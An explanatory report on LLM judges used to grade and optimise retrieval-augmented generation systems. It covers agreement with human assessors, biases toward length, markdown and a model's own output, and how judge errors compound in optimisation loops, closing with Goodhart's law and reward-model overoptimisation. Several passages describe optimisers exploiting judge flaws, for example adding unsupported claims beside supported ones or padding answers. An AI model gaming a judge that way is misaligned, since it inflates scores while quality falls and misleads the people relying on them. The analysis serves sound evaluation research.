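# How LLM judges fail when retrieval-augmented generation systems are optimised against them

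## Retrieval-augmented generation, LLM judges and the loops that join them

A large language model (LLM) on its own answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first retrieves passages relevant to a request, and the model answers from them. Companies use RAG for questions about their own documents, for customer support and for knowledge management. An LLM judge is a language model used to score, compare or criticise another system's output, and many RAG developers use one to grade their systems' answers. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Insider Knowledge* that developers increasingly use these judges to optimise RAG systems as well as to evaluate them. The judge's mistakes can then change the system, and the same judge goes on to assess the changed system's output.

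### From a request to a cited answer

The survey *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2026) writes retrieval-augmented generation as a = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ). For a query q, a retriever selects the k highest-ranked documents from a collection, and a language model, the generator G, produces the answer a from the query and those documents. Either step can fail. The retriever may miss the evidence, leaving the generator to fill the gap with something plausible, or it may return irrelevant passages that crowd out good ones. Even when the retriever finds the right passages, the generator may ignore them and answer from memory.

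The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides an example in which every stage is visible. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) follows one of the track's 105 requests throughout. The request is about the effect of sport on society (athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business) and how equipment, training and mindset shape both athletes and the popularity of different sports. Competing systems had to search a collection of web passages and return an answer of at most 400 words, divided into sentences, citing the passages behind each one.

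Two of the passages show what a retriever might return. One, from an essay on sport and the Olympic movement, deals only with sport's place in society. The other covers college scholarships, racial integration and the money in modern sport. The sample answer, by Qwen3 32B, has thirteen sentences. Nine have a citation, including one on college athletes who bring in revenue but often receive no salary. The other four, including one on Black women in field hockey and golf, have no citation.

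### What a judge receives and returns

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether cited passages supported the sentences citing them. For each judgement, they gave it one sentence from an answer, one passage that the sentence cited, and a page of instructions. The instructions suggested checking whether one could put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence. GPT-4o returned only "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support".

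Other judges return different kinds of output. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* includes prompts that require a score from 0 to 3. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a true-or-false (pass-or-fail) verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10, and they vary whether the judge also writes a critique. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) defines a pairwise judge as one that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a preference or, in some versions, a tie. A judge can also return a list of defects, which is the most useful form for a system that has to repair its answer.

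Judges also differ in the inputs they receive. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that general-purpose judges receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a correct answer, while judges built to check grounding also receive the retrieved passages. Standard templates have no place for the system's own instructions or the tools it called. Kumar and colleagues call a judge *blind* when it lacks the material the output had to respect, and *informed* when the same judge has it.

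A *reference-free* judge scores an output without a known correct answer, though it may have access to every retrieved passage. Most RAG teams need judges of this kind because they rarely have correct answers on file for their users' questions.

### The usual judgements, and how they come apart

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed three reference-free measures for RAG. The open-source tool TruLens introduced nearly the same three that year under the name "RAG triad".

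*Relevance of the passages* is how closely the retrieved text relates to the request. In Ragas, a model extracts the retrieved sentences that could help answer the question. The score is their share of all retrieved sentences, so irrelevant sentences lower it. At TREC, language models drafted nine sub-topics for the sports request, and human annotators reviewed them. Assessors then graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many sub-topics it covered. The Olympic essay got a 2, and the passage on scholarships, integration and business got a 4.

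*Groundedness*, which Ragas calls faithfulness, is whether the retrieved passages support the claims in the answer. A model breaks the answer into a set of short statements S, then answers yes or no to whether each one follows from the passages. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where V is the set of statements that got a yes.

*Answer relevance* is whether the answer addresses the question. To measure it, Ragas has a model read only the answer and write n questions that the answer might address. It then converts these and the real question into vectors and averages the similarity between the real question and each generated one, AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ). Es and colleagues state that this score does not consider whether the answer is true.

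*Nugget coverage* is the share of expected facts, or nuggets, that appear in the answer. The method goes back to TREC's 2003 question-answering track. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) divides nuggets into "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are worth having but not essential. Its main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully states. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) introduced ARGUE, a framework for grading longer cited reports. ARGUE's nuggets are questions with answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes the eight yes-or-no judgements behind ARGUE's scores and an automatic version, Auto-ARGUE, in which an LLM makes them. Nugget coverage is not quite reference-free, since the list of nuggets works as an answer key.

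*Citation support* is the share of citations whose documents support the sentences that cite them. It is narrower than groundedness, because a claim that is supported by the third passage but cites the fifth is grounded but badly cited. TREC gives full support a weight of 1 and partial support 0.5, then divides the total by the number of citations to get weighted precision and by the number of sentences to get weighted recall. If an answer's first sentence has partial support, its second has full support and its third cites nothing, its two citations give a weighted precision of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and a weighted recall of (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the sample answer on sport could not score above 9/13, or about 0.69, on recall, even if every citation fully supported its sentence.

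The sports request shows how far these judgements can diverge. Upadhyay and colleagues set three answer sentences against the passage with the top relevance grade:

| What the answer sentence claims | Support from the passage |
|---|---|
| Sport's impact on society has many sides: pay, inclusion, culture, business | Full |
| Jackie Robinson's breaking of the colour bar still resonates, but racial inequality remains a critical concern | Partial |
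| COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship but also prompted solidarity | None |

The citation for the COVID-19 sentence fails, even though the sentence may be true and the passage is as relevant as a passage can be. The first sentence, by contrast, is on topic and fully supported, but it does little more than turn the request into a statement, and it fully states none of the five nuggets that Upadhyay and colleagues print for this request. The response they graded against those five fully stated the nugget that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial, but only partly stated two other vital ones. It would therefore score one in three on these nuggets, although all three themes appear in it.

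Scores for whole systems also diverge. According to *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), the best report-writing systems scored nearly 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure, while the best citation precision was only about 0.3. Optimising a system for one of these measures therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### Why people hand the grading to a model

Human assessors can make all these judgements, but at TREC they do so for only a fraction of the material. Pradeep and colleagues found that an assessor took roughly two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one topic from scratch, and about one hour to correct a model's draft. Systems in the 2024 track could cite up to twenty passages per sentence. The budget allowed assessors to check only the first passage cited for each sentence, on 36 of the 301 topics, which still required almost 11,000 assessments.

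Speed is the harder limit for anyone improving a system round by round. Kumar and colleagues used expert-annotated collections of a few thousand outputs each, a volume they say a deployed system can produce in seconds.

There is also no simple mechanical test. A program can run code against its tests or check a sum more easily than it can tell whether a paragraph on college players without salaries amounts to the claim that athletes' pay is unequal. Pradeep and colleagues stress that an answer can contain a nugget without sharing a single word with it.

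This case is weaker than it looks for groundedness. Kumar and colleagues tested a small entailment model, which only checks whether a statement follows from a text, and organised its results as a graph linking claims to evidence. On grounded text, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge given the same sources, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase heavily, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty text and on sound text) fell to 0.522, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives.

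### Five routes from a verdict back to the system

1. *Revising an answer.* The system rewrites its output in response to the judge's complaints. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a retrieval-based agent for Canadian and Quebec law with a "self-healing loop" of critique and revision.

2. *Choosing among candidates or prompts.* The judge's opinion decides which of several answers, or which wording of the instructions, survives. Elganayni (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for legal questions on feedback from two judges. Prompts tuned on a lenient judge's feedback carried over to a strict one better than the reverse, so some of the judge's temperament had ended up in the prompt.

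3. *Training the model.* The judge's verdicts become rewards, and training shifts the model's parameters towards answers that earn more of them. Zhang and colleagues do this for medical and scientific questions (without retrieval). Their judge marks each criterion on a list true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight available.

4. *Deciding what the system stores for later retrieval.* A verdict can add, remove or correct material that future answers will draw on. *RAGAL* (2026), on a technical-support assistant at a government agency, describes a judge whose verdicts include a flag for gaps in the document collection. The developers let no single verdict trigger an edit without human confirmation. They had reason: when people audited 21 verdicts, about 76% were sound, and in one case the judge had failed an answer that matched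 the known solution almost word for word.

5. *Guiding the design of the next system.* Developers build into the system the things its evaluator checks. Dietz and colleagues study Crucible, a RAG system that drafts its own question-and-answer nuggets in the style of ARGUE and writes its report around them. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a version that also checks coverage and support before it delivers the report.

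### Closed loops, bias and noise

In a closed loop, the judge's output changes the system, and the judge then grades the changed system's output. (Kumar and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a system that revises its own answer using the judge's report while a program checks the result.) In a one-off evaluation, the grades are not used to change the system. At TREC, for example, participants submit finished answers, assessors and models grade them, and the grades go into a table.

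Over time, a series of one-off evaluations can become a slow loop of the fifth kind, even if nobody planned it. Dietz and colleagues point out that evaluators routinely publish their prompts, scripts and judges, so the next year's entrants can use them while building their systems.

In a one-off evaluation, a judge's errors make the scores wrong, but the ranking of systems may still be correct if the errors affect all of them equally. In a closed loop, the optimiser keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that raise it only because the judge is wrong. The damage over repeated rounds depends heavily on whether the error is bias, which shifts scores in the same direction each time, or noise, which varies from run to run.

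The correct label for the sentence about Jackie Robinson is partial support. A judge that reads it five times and answers "full" twice and "partial" three times is noisy, while one that answers "full" every time is consistently wrong. If the second judge also answers "full" whenever only half of a sentence is supported, an optimiser can raise the score by attaching unsupported claims to supported ones.

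Zhang and colleagues measure stability and accuracy separately. For stability, they have the judge assess the same response against the same criterion five times and average the agreement across the ten pairs of verdicts. For accuracy, they compare the verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models, so an error shared by all three would count as correct. Neither measure is enough to predict how useful a judge will be in a loop. Training with ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than training with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. One likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties. The training method learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all the answers get the same reward.

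Repeated calls to the same judge expose noise in its scores, and averaging the scores reduces it. This doesn't reveal or remove bias, because a judge that makes the same error every time gives consistent scores. Detecting bias requires labels from outside the judge, either from people or from a fixed ground truth.

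## How closely LLM judges agree with people on grounded answers

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by having people grade the same finished answers, which come from systems that were not optimised against either set of grades. They then compare either the individual verdicts or the system rankings that the grades produce. A judge can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

### Agreement on single answers and on rankings

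Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but is too high when both raters mostly use one label. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying conversations in computational science, two LLM judges each matched human raters on 71.2% of cases for one yes-or-no measure. Kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about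 46% of cases.

To measure agreement on graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises each miss by the square of its distance. A judge in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave the same five-level score as a panel of experts on only 66.7% of 135 examples, but all but two of its scores were within one level of the panel's, and the weighted kappa was 0.84. That kappa is a fair summary for a one-off evaluation. When a system is optimised against the judge, it would also help to know whether the one-level misses are mostly in the same direction.

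A judge's scores can correlate strongly with people's even when the judge is biased. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

Kendall's tau is the standard measure of how closely two rankings agree. It compares the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order (C) with the number they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D), so a tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on nine pairs in ten.

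Suppose that people and a judge each grade ten answers from three RAG systems:

| System | People pass | Judge passes | Both pass | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 of 10 |

The judge ranks the systems perfectly (τ = 1), but its verdicts match people's on only 16 of the 30 answers, or 53%. The judge and the people each pass half of the answers, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is about 0.07. This judge would be a good guide to which system to buy, but it would not help anyone decide which of system B's answers to repair.

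### Citation support at TREC 2024

The support evaluation by Thakur and colleagues is a milder case of the same thing. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o both labelled how well each cited passage supported its answer sentence, using the same pairs from 45 submitted systems. The assessors made 6,742 judgements from scratch on 22 topics, and another 4,165 on 14 other topics where they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

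GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same label to 56% of the pairs that the assessors labelled from scratch, and to 72% of the pairs where they could see GPT-4o's label. Kappa, calculated from the published label counts, is about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively. The higher figures are weak evidence of independent agreement, because GPT-4o's label could have influenced the assessors. The two sets of pairs also came from different topics.

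GPT-4o graded support more generously than the human assessors did, most often by giving "partial support" where the assessor saw none. It gave "no support" to 18% of the from-scratch pairs, while the assessors gave it to 35%. With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for full, partial and no support, the average pair scored 0.64 from GPT-4o and 0.53 from the assessors.

The rankings of the 45 systems were still close, with every tau above 0.79, as expected if the generosity helped all systems about equally.

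Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors and had an independent person judge them afresh. On the from-scratch topics, that person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. If the independent judge was correct, and so were the labels on which GPT-4o and the assessors already agreed, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of pairs and the assessors on about 70%. On those assumptions, the kappa of 0.33 reflects a good deal of human error as well as GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and suspect that they sometimes relied on what they already knew about the topic.

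However, this is one person's reading, and that person also favoured one label, marking half of the sample "full support". The assessors had labelled 47% "no support", and GPT-4o had labelled about half "partial support".

Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt, also chose "partial support" for about half of the sample. On the from-scratch pairs, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models come from different companies but shared much of the same tendency, so agreement between LLM judges is poor evidence that either is right.

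One of GPT-4o's errors was that it sometimes failed to check the whole sentence, especially the end, and leaned towards "full support". An optimiser can exploit this kind of error by adding unsupported claims to supported ones.

### Nuggets in 2024 and 2025

An LLM has more chances to differ from people when it scores nugget coverage, because it can choose the relevant documents, write the nuggets and check whether the answers contain them. Pradeep and colleagues automated all three steps with GPT-4o and UMBRELA, an LLM relevance judge, and compared the resulting scores for the same 45 systems with human scores on 56 topics.

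On 36 topics, NIST's assessors edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, then checked the answers for those nuggets by hand. The automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 against the ranking from the assessors' scores, based on the share of vital nuggets fully stated. On the other 20 topics, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch and checked the answers by hand, and tau fell to 0.727. Part of the drop comes from having fewer topics, since tau was 0.826 with only 20 topics of the first kind. The rest may be anchoring, because assessors who edit a model's draft are likely to end up with nuggets that resemble it.

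Agreement was far weaker within single topics. The average tau per topic ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the conditions and the score used, so roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate for debugging individual answers.

Much of this weakness came from the choice of nuggets. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked answers against them, the average tau per topic rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This suggests that a team with a few hours of expert time would do better to use them on editing nuggets than on grading answers.

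GPT-4o was slightly stricter than the assessors in this role. It judged 27.2% of the edited nuggets to be fully stated, while the assessors judged 35.6% to be, and it used the label "partial" nearly three times as often as they did.

A year later, the LLM judge was more lenient than the human assessors instead of stricter. Upadhyay and colleagues report scores for twenty TREC 2025 systems on 22 requests, with NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 checking answers against the same edited nuggets. On average, the assessors found that systems fully stated 0.25 of the vital nuggets, while GPT-4.1 put the share at 0.34. GPT-4.1 scored every system higher than the assessors did. The cause is unclear because the model, the requests and the way of drafting nuggets had all changed since 2024. But a team that adjusted its 2025 scores to correct for the strictness seen in 2024 would have moved them further from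 the assessors' scores.

The LLM judges again agreed with people more closely on rankings than on scores. Calculated from the rounded published figures, tau between the assessors' ranking and GPT-4.1's was about 0.84, or about 0.78 when the models' nuggets were left unedited. On citation support, Upadhyay and colleagues found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B agreed closely with people on how systems ranked, but its scores for individual requests were scattered.

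Grading the relevance of single passages was harder still. In a separate task, participants submitted automatic grades on the five-level scale, and the best submissions had agreement fractions of 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors.

### Position, length, style and a model's own output

Comparing a judge with people can show that the judge is biased, but it seldom shows why. To isolate a cause, researchers build pairs of equally good answers that differ in only one respect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) scores each bias as b = P(prefers the target) − P(prefers the other), where 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks the target. For position bias, the two answers are identical and the target is the one shown first. For length bias, the target is the original answer padded to about 2.8 times its length. For style bias, the two answers have the same content, but the target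 is in markdown with headings and bullet points and the other is in plain prose.

| Judge | Length | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Style had the largest effect on four of the five judges. The exception was Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik gave 30 of the style pairs to two human annotators. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, a wide gap even though the human sample is small. The length results are less certain because each rests on 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs. All five judges could usually tell when an answer was longer because it was more complete.

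Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, which Soumik calls negligible. However, the test was easy because the two answers in each pair were identical, so a judge could simply call a tie. Order may matter more on real pairs. When Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties, its agreement with people on MT-Bench (a set of chat answers with human preferences) rose by 4.7 percentage points. The tie rule may account for some of that gain. Soumik also cites Bellibatlu, who found that eight of nine judges ended up always choosing the first answer on pairwise tasks.

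The most effective remedy in Soumik's comparison was to judge each pair of answers in both orders, using a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0% (κ = 0.549), the best result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained little. MT-Bench covers general chat answers rather than cited reports. The paper is also inconsistent about how many gains survive statistical correction, giving three in one place and two in another.

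When a RAG developer grades one answer at a time, presentation order doesn't matter, but answers still vary in length and formatting. If padding or bullet points raise the score, adding them is among the easiest changes an optimiser can make.

Testing for *self-preference* requires a different test, which pairs an answer from the judge's own model family with one from another family. On Soumik's original 50 pairs, which compared Gemini's answers with Claude's, judges varied in their preferences and did not consistently favour their own family's answers.

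Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, report a clearer case. Their system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form "entity, relation, entity", from which the experimenters have deleted some facts. The system uses Qwen2.5-7B to fill the gaps from retrieved text. Qwen was systematically more lenient than an independent judge, DeepSeek-V3, when it judged whether the text supported its own completions, but not when it judged a rival method's. Overall, kappa between the two judges was 0.554.

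Selection may explain part of this apparent self-preference. Before the system accepts a fact, Qwen checks it against the text. Qwen's verdict makes up 65% of a combined score that must reach 0.5, so a fact that Qwen rejects scores at most 0.35 and is left out. Every accepted completion had therefore already passed Qwen's check, while the rival's completions had not. A judge tends to look lenient on material it has already filtered. Kang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for all their strict support figures to avoid this circularity.

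Leniency here is also measured against another judge's reading of the text, not against the truth. Among completions that matched the deleted facts, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in the collection.

### When the same judge disagrees with itself

All of these comparisons assume that a judge's scores are stable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges often give the same text different scores on different runs, and that in the worst cases the ratings are almost arbitrary.

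Inconsistency of this kind limits how well a judge can agree with anyone. If random errors flip one in five of its yes-or-no verdicts, two runs of the same judge will match on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items.

Random error in judgements does much less harm to system rankings than to scores for single answers, because the error in an average of independent judgements shrinks with the square root of their number. The from-scratch support evaluation at TREC had about 150 judgements per system. If the random error in a single judgement were typically 0.3, the error in a system's average would be 0.3/√150, or about 0.02. For one answer with ten cited sentences, it would be about 0.09, which could make a revision look better when nothing has improved.

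### Where agreement is high and where it falls

LLM judges agree with people most on tasks where they have a correct answer to compare with. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI agents, a Qwen3 32B judge was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the system's answer was correct. It matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items.

Han and colleagues tested the same kind of task on RAG answers. Three experts and 54 LLM judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, using three possible grades. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or slightly better. The cut-off for "about as well" is rough because it depends on the spread of only three human pairings. Newer models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation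 with the experts, at 0.880, while GPT-5-chat reached 0.809.

A judge given a reference answer mainly has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Without one, it must compare each claim with a long passage, as in the TREC support task, where kappa was about 0.33.

LLM judges and people also agree less on the middle grades of a scale. At TREC, GPT-4o and people agreed most often on full support or no support, and much of their disagreement came from the "partial" grade, for both citations and nuggets.

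Finally, a judge separates good systems from bad ones more easily than it separates good ones from each other. The systems in the TREC support evaluation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8 on weighted precision, and that spread helps produce a high tau. The ten systems that people scored highest are harder to rank. On the 22 from-scratch topics, those ten spanned 0.15 points, and GPT-4o ordered 41 of their 45 pairs as the assessors did. On the other 14 topics, the top ten spanned only 0.08 points, and GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on 23 of the 44 untied pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Tau across all 45 systems was still above 0.79 on those topics. An optimiser that compares a system with a slightly altered version usually faces differences as small as those among the top ten on these 14 topics.

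## How judge errors accumulate over repeated rounds

When two versions of a system differ that little, the judge's error can determine which one is kept, and the next round starts from that version. Three simple models show what noise and bias do over repeated rounds. Their numbers are illustrative unless the text cites a source.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose that a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. The system writes n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's true quality exceeds that of a random candidate by

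gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between score and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner's score is m(n) standard deviations above the mean score. But a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above the mean in quality, because part of a high score is luck.

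Since m(8) is about 1.42, a perfect judge choosing among eight candidates would raise quality by 1.42 standard deviations, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 would raise it by 0.71. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the scores is twice that of quality, so the winner's score is 2.85 quality standard deviations above the mean, four times the real gain. If each run has new noise, judging the winner again will give a score about 0.71 quality standard deviations above the mean on average. A loop that requires later versions to beat the original score will then reject some that are better.

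This kind of noise wastes effort, but expected quality still rises from round to round, since m(n) is 1.77 with sixteen candidates. That result depends on the distributions being normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and shows that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme quality, higher scores among the top candidates go with *lower* quality. A very high score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent answer.

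To choose between candidate answers, a judge needs scores that correlate with quality among answers to the same request. A judge that gives 9 to every answer to an easy request and 4 to every answer to a hard one may correlate well with quality across requests, but it can't choose between two answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both correlations on 5,000 chat prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

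For eight candidates, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.67 standard deviations using the overall correlation and 0.38 using the within-prompt correlation. The 0.38 is in within-prompt standard deviations, which are smaller than overall ones because only 19% of the variance lies among answers to the same prompt. Converted to overall standard deviations, the expected gain is about 0.17, a quarter of the 0.67 that the overall correlation suggests.

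### Following a bias

Suppose the judge overrates some feature of an answer, such as its length. Each added unit of the feature increases the score by b through this bias and lowers the true quality by c. Because the score also reflects quality, the net change in the score is b − c per unit. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, ten rounds that each add one unit raise the score by 2.0 and lower the quality by 1.0.

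If the optimiser can change the feature, the loop drifts when b is greater than c and c is zero or more. If c is greater than b, each unit of the feature lowers the score and the optimiser drops the change, so a mild bias towards something plainly harmful does little damage. If c is negative, the feature improves answers, and quality rises with the score, though the score overstates the gain.

Optimising against a biased judge can raise quality at first and then lower it. Suppose that the optimiser always makes the change that raises the score most, and that it can find real improvements worth 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It makes the largest three, and quality rises by 1.2. It then passes over the last improvement, because adding another unit of the feature the judge is biased towards raises the score by 0.2. After seven rounds of adding that feature, the score is 2.6 above its starting point,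 but quality has fallen back to only 0.5 above its own. Because the score rose in every round, someone tracking only the score could not tell that quality had peaked after the third.

In practice, c, the quality lost with each added unit of the feature, is unlikely to stay constant. Headings, for example, may help a reader at first but get in the way once there are forty of them. If c rises as the feature accumulates, the loop eventually stops by itself when the next unit would lower quality by as much as the bias raises the score, but by then quality has already peaked and started to fall.

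### Fixing some answers and breaking others

In a revision loop, let p be the share of sound answers. If one round fixes a share f of the faulty answers and breaks a share k of the sound ones, the new share is

p′ = (1 − k)p + f(1 − p)

If each round repairs a fraction f of the unsound answers and breaks a fraction k of the sound ones, the share of sound answers stops changing at f/(f + k), where repairs equal breakages. Each round multiplies the gap between the current share and this limit by 1 − f − k. With f = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the limit is 75%. A system that starts below the limit, at 50%, improves to 60%, 66% and then 70%, while one that starts above it, at 90%, falls to 84%, 80% and then 78%.

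The judge affects both rates. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty answers and the reviser repairs half of those, so f is 0.4. If the judge also flags 20% of sound answers and the reviser spoils 30% of those, k is 0.06 and the limit is 87%. If it instead flags 60% of sound answers, k rises to 0.18 and the limit drops to 69%. A system that starts with 80% sound answers would therefore improve in the first case and get worse in the second, even though the judge catches the same share of faulty answers in both.

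In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recursion for models that answer the same question again without a judge. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixes and breakages after one round of self-revision, again without outside feedback. The limits in this table follow from those counts:

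| Model and task | Correct at start | Fixed (f) | Broken (k) | Limit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no reading questions | 86% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

Llama 3.1 70B corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but its accuracy still fell because it started above its limit. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25 points even though it changed almost a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

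The model's weak point is that it assumes constant rates. Easy faults probably get fixed first, which would leave harder ones and lower f. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), most accuracy curves were fairly flat after the first of five rounds. The loop itself can also worsen the rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave the LLM only its latest answer, whereas many refinement systems keep earlier drafts in context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy over successive refinements, while majority voting over independent attempts by the same LLM steadily improved. It attributes the loss to errors in earlier drafts pulling later drafts towards them.

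### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

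*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In *regressional* Goodhart, part of the winner's score is luck. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal, as when longer answers are better up to a point but the judge keeps rewarding length beyond it. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal only share a cause. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the optimised system manipulates the measure.

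### Reward-model overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimise against an imperfect judge before true quality falls. The judges were reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

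They did this in two ways: best-of-n selection, and reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the model's parameters. As the measure of optimisation they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

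The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Both formulas give curves that rise and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its entire gain at twice that distance. RL peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its entire gain at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 candidates.

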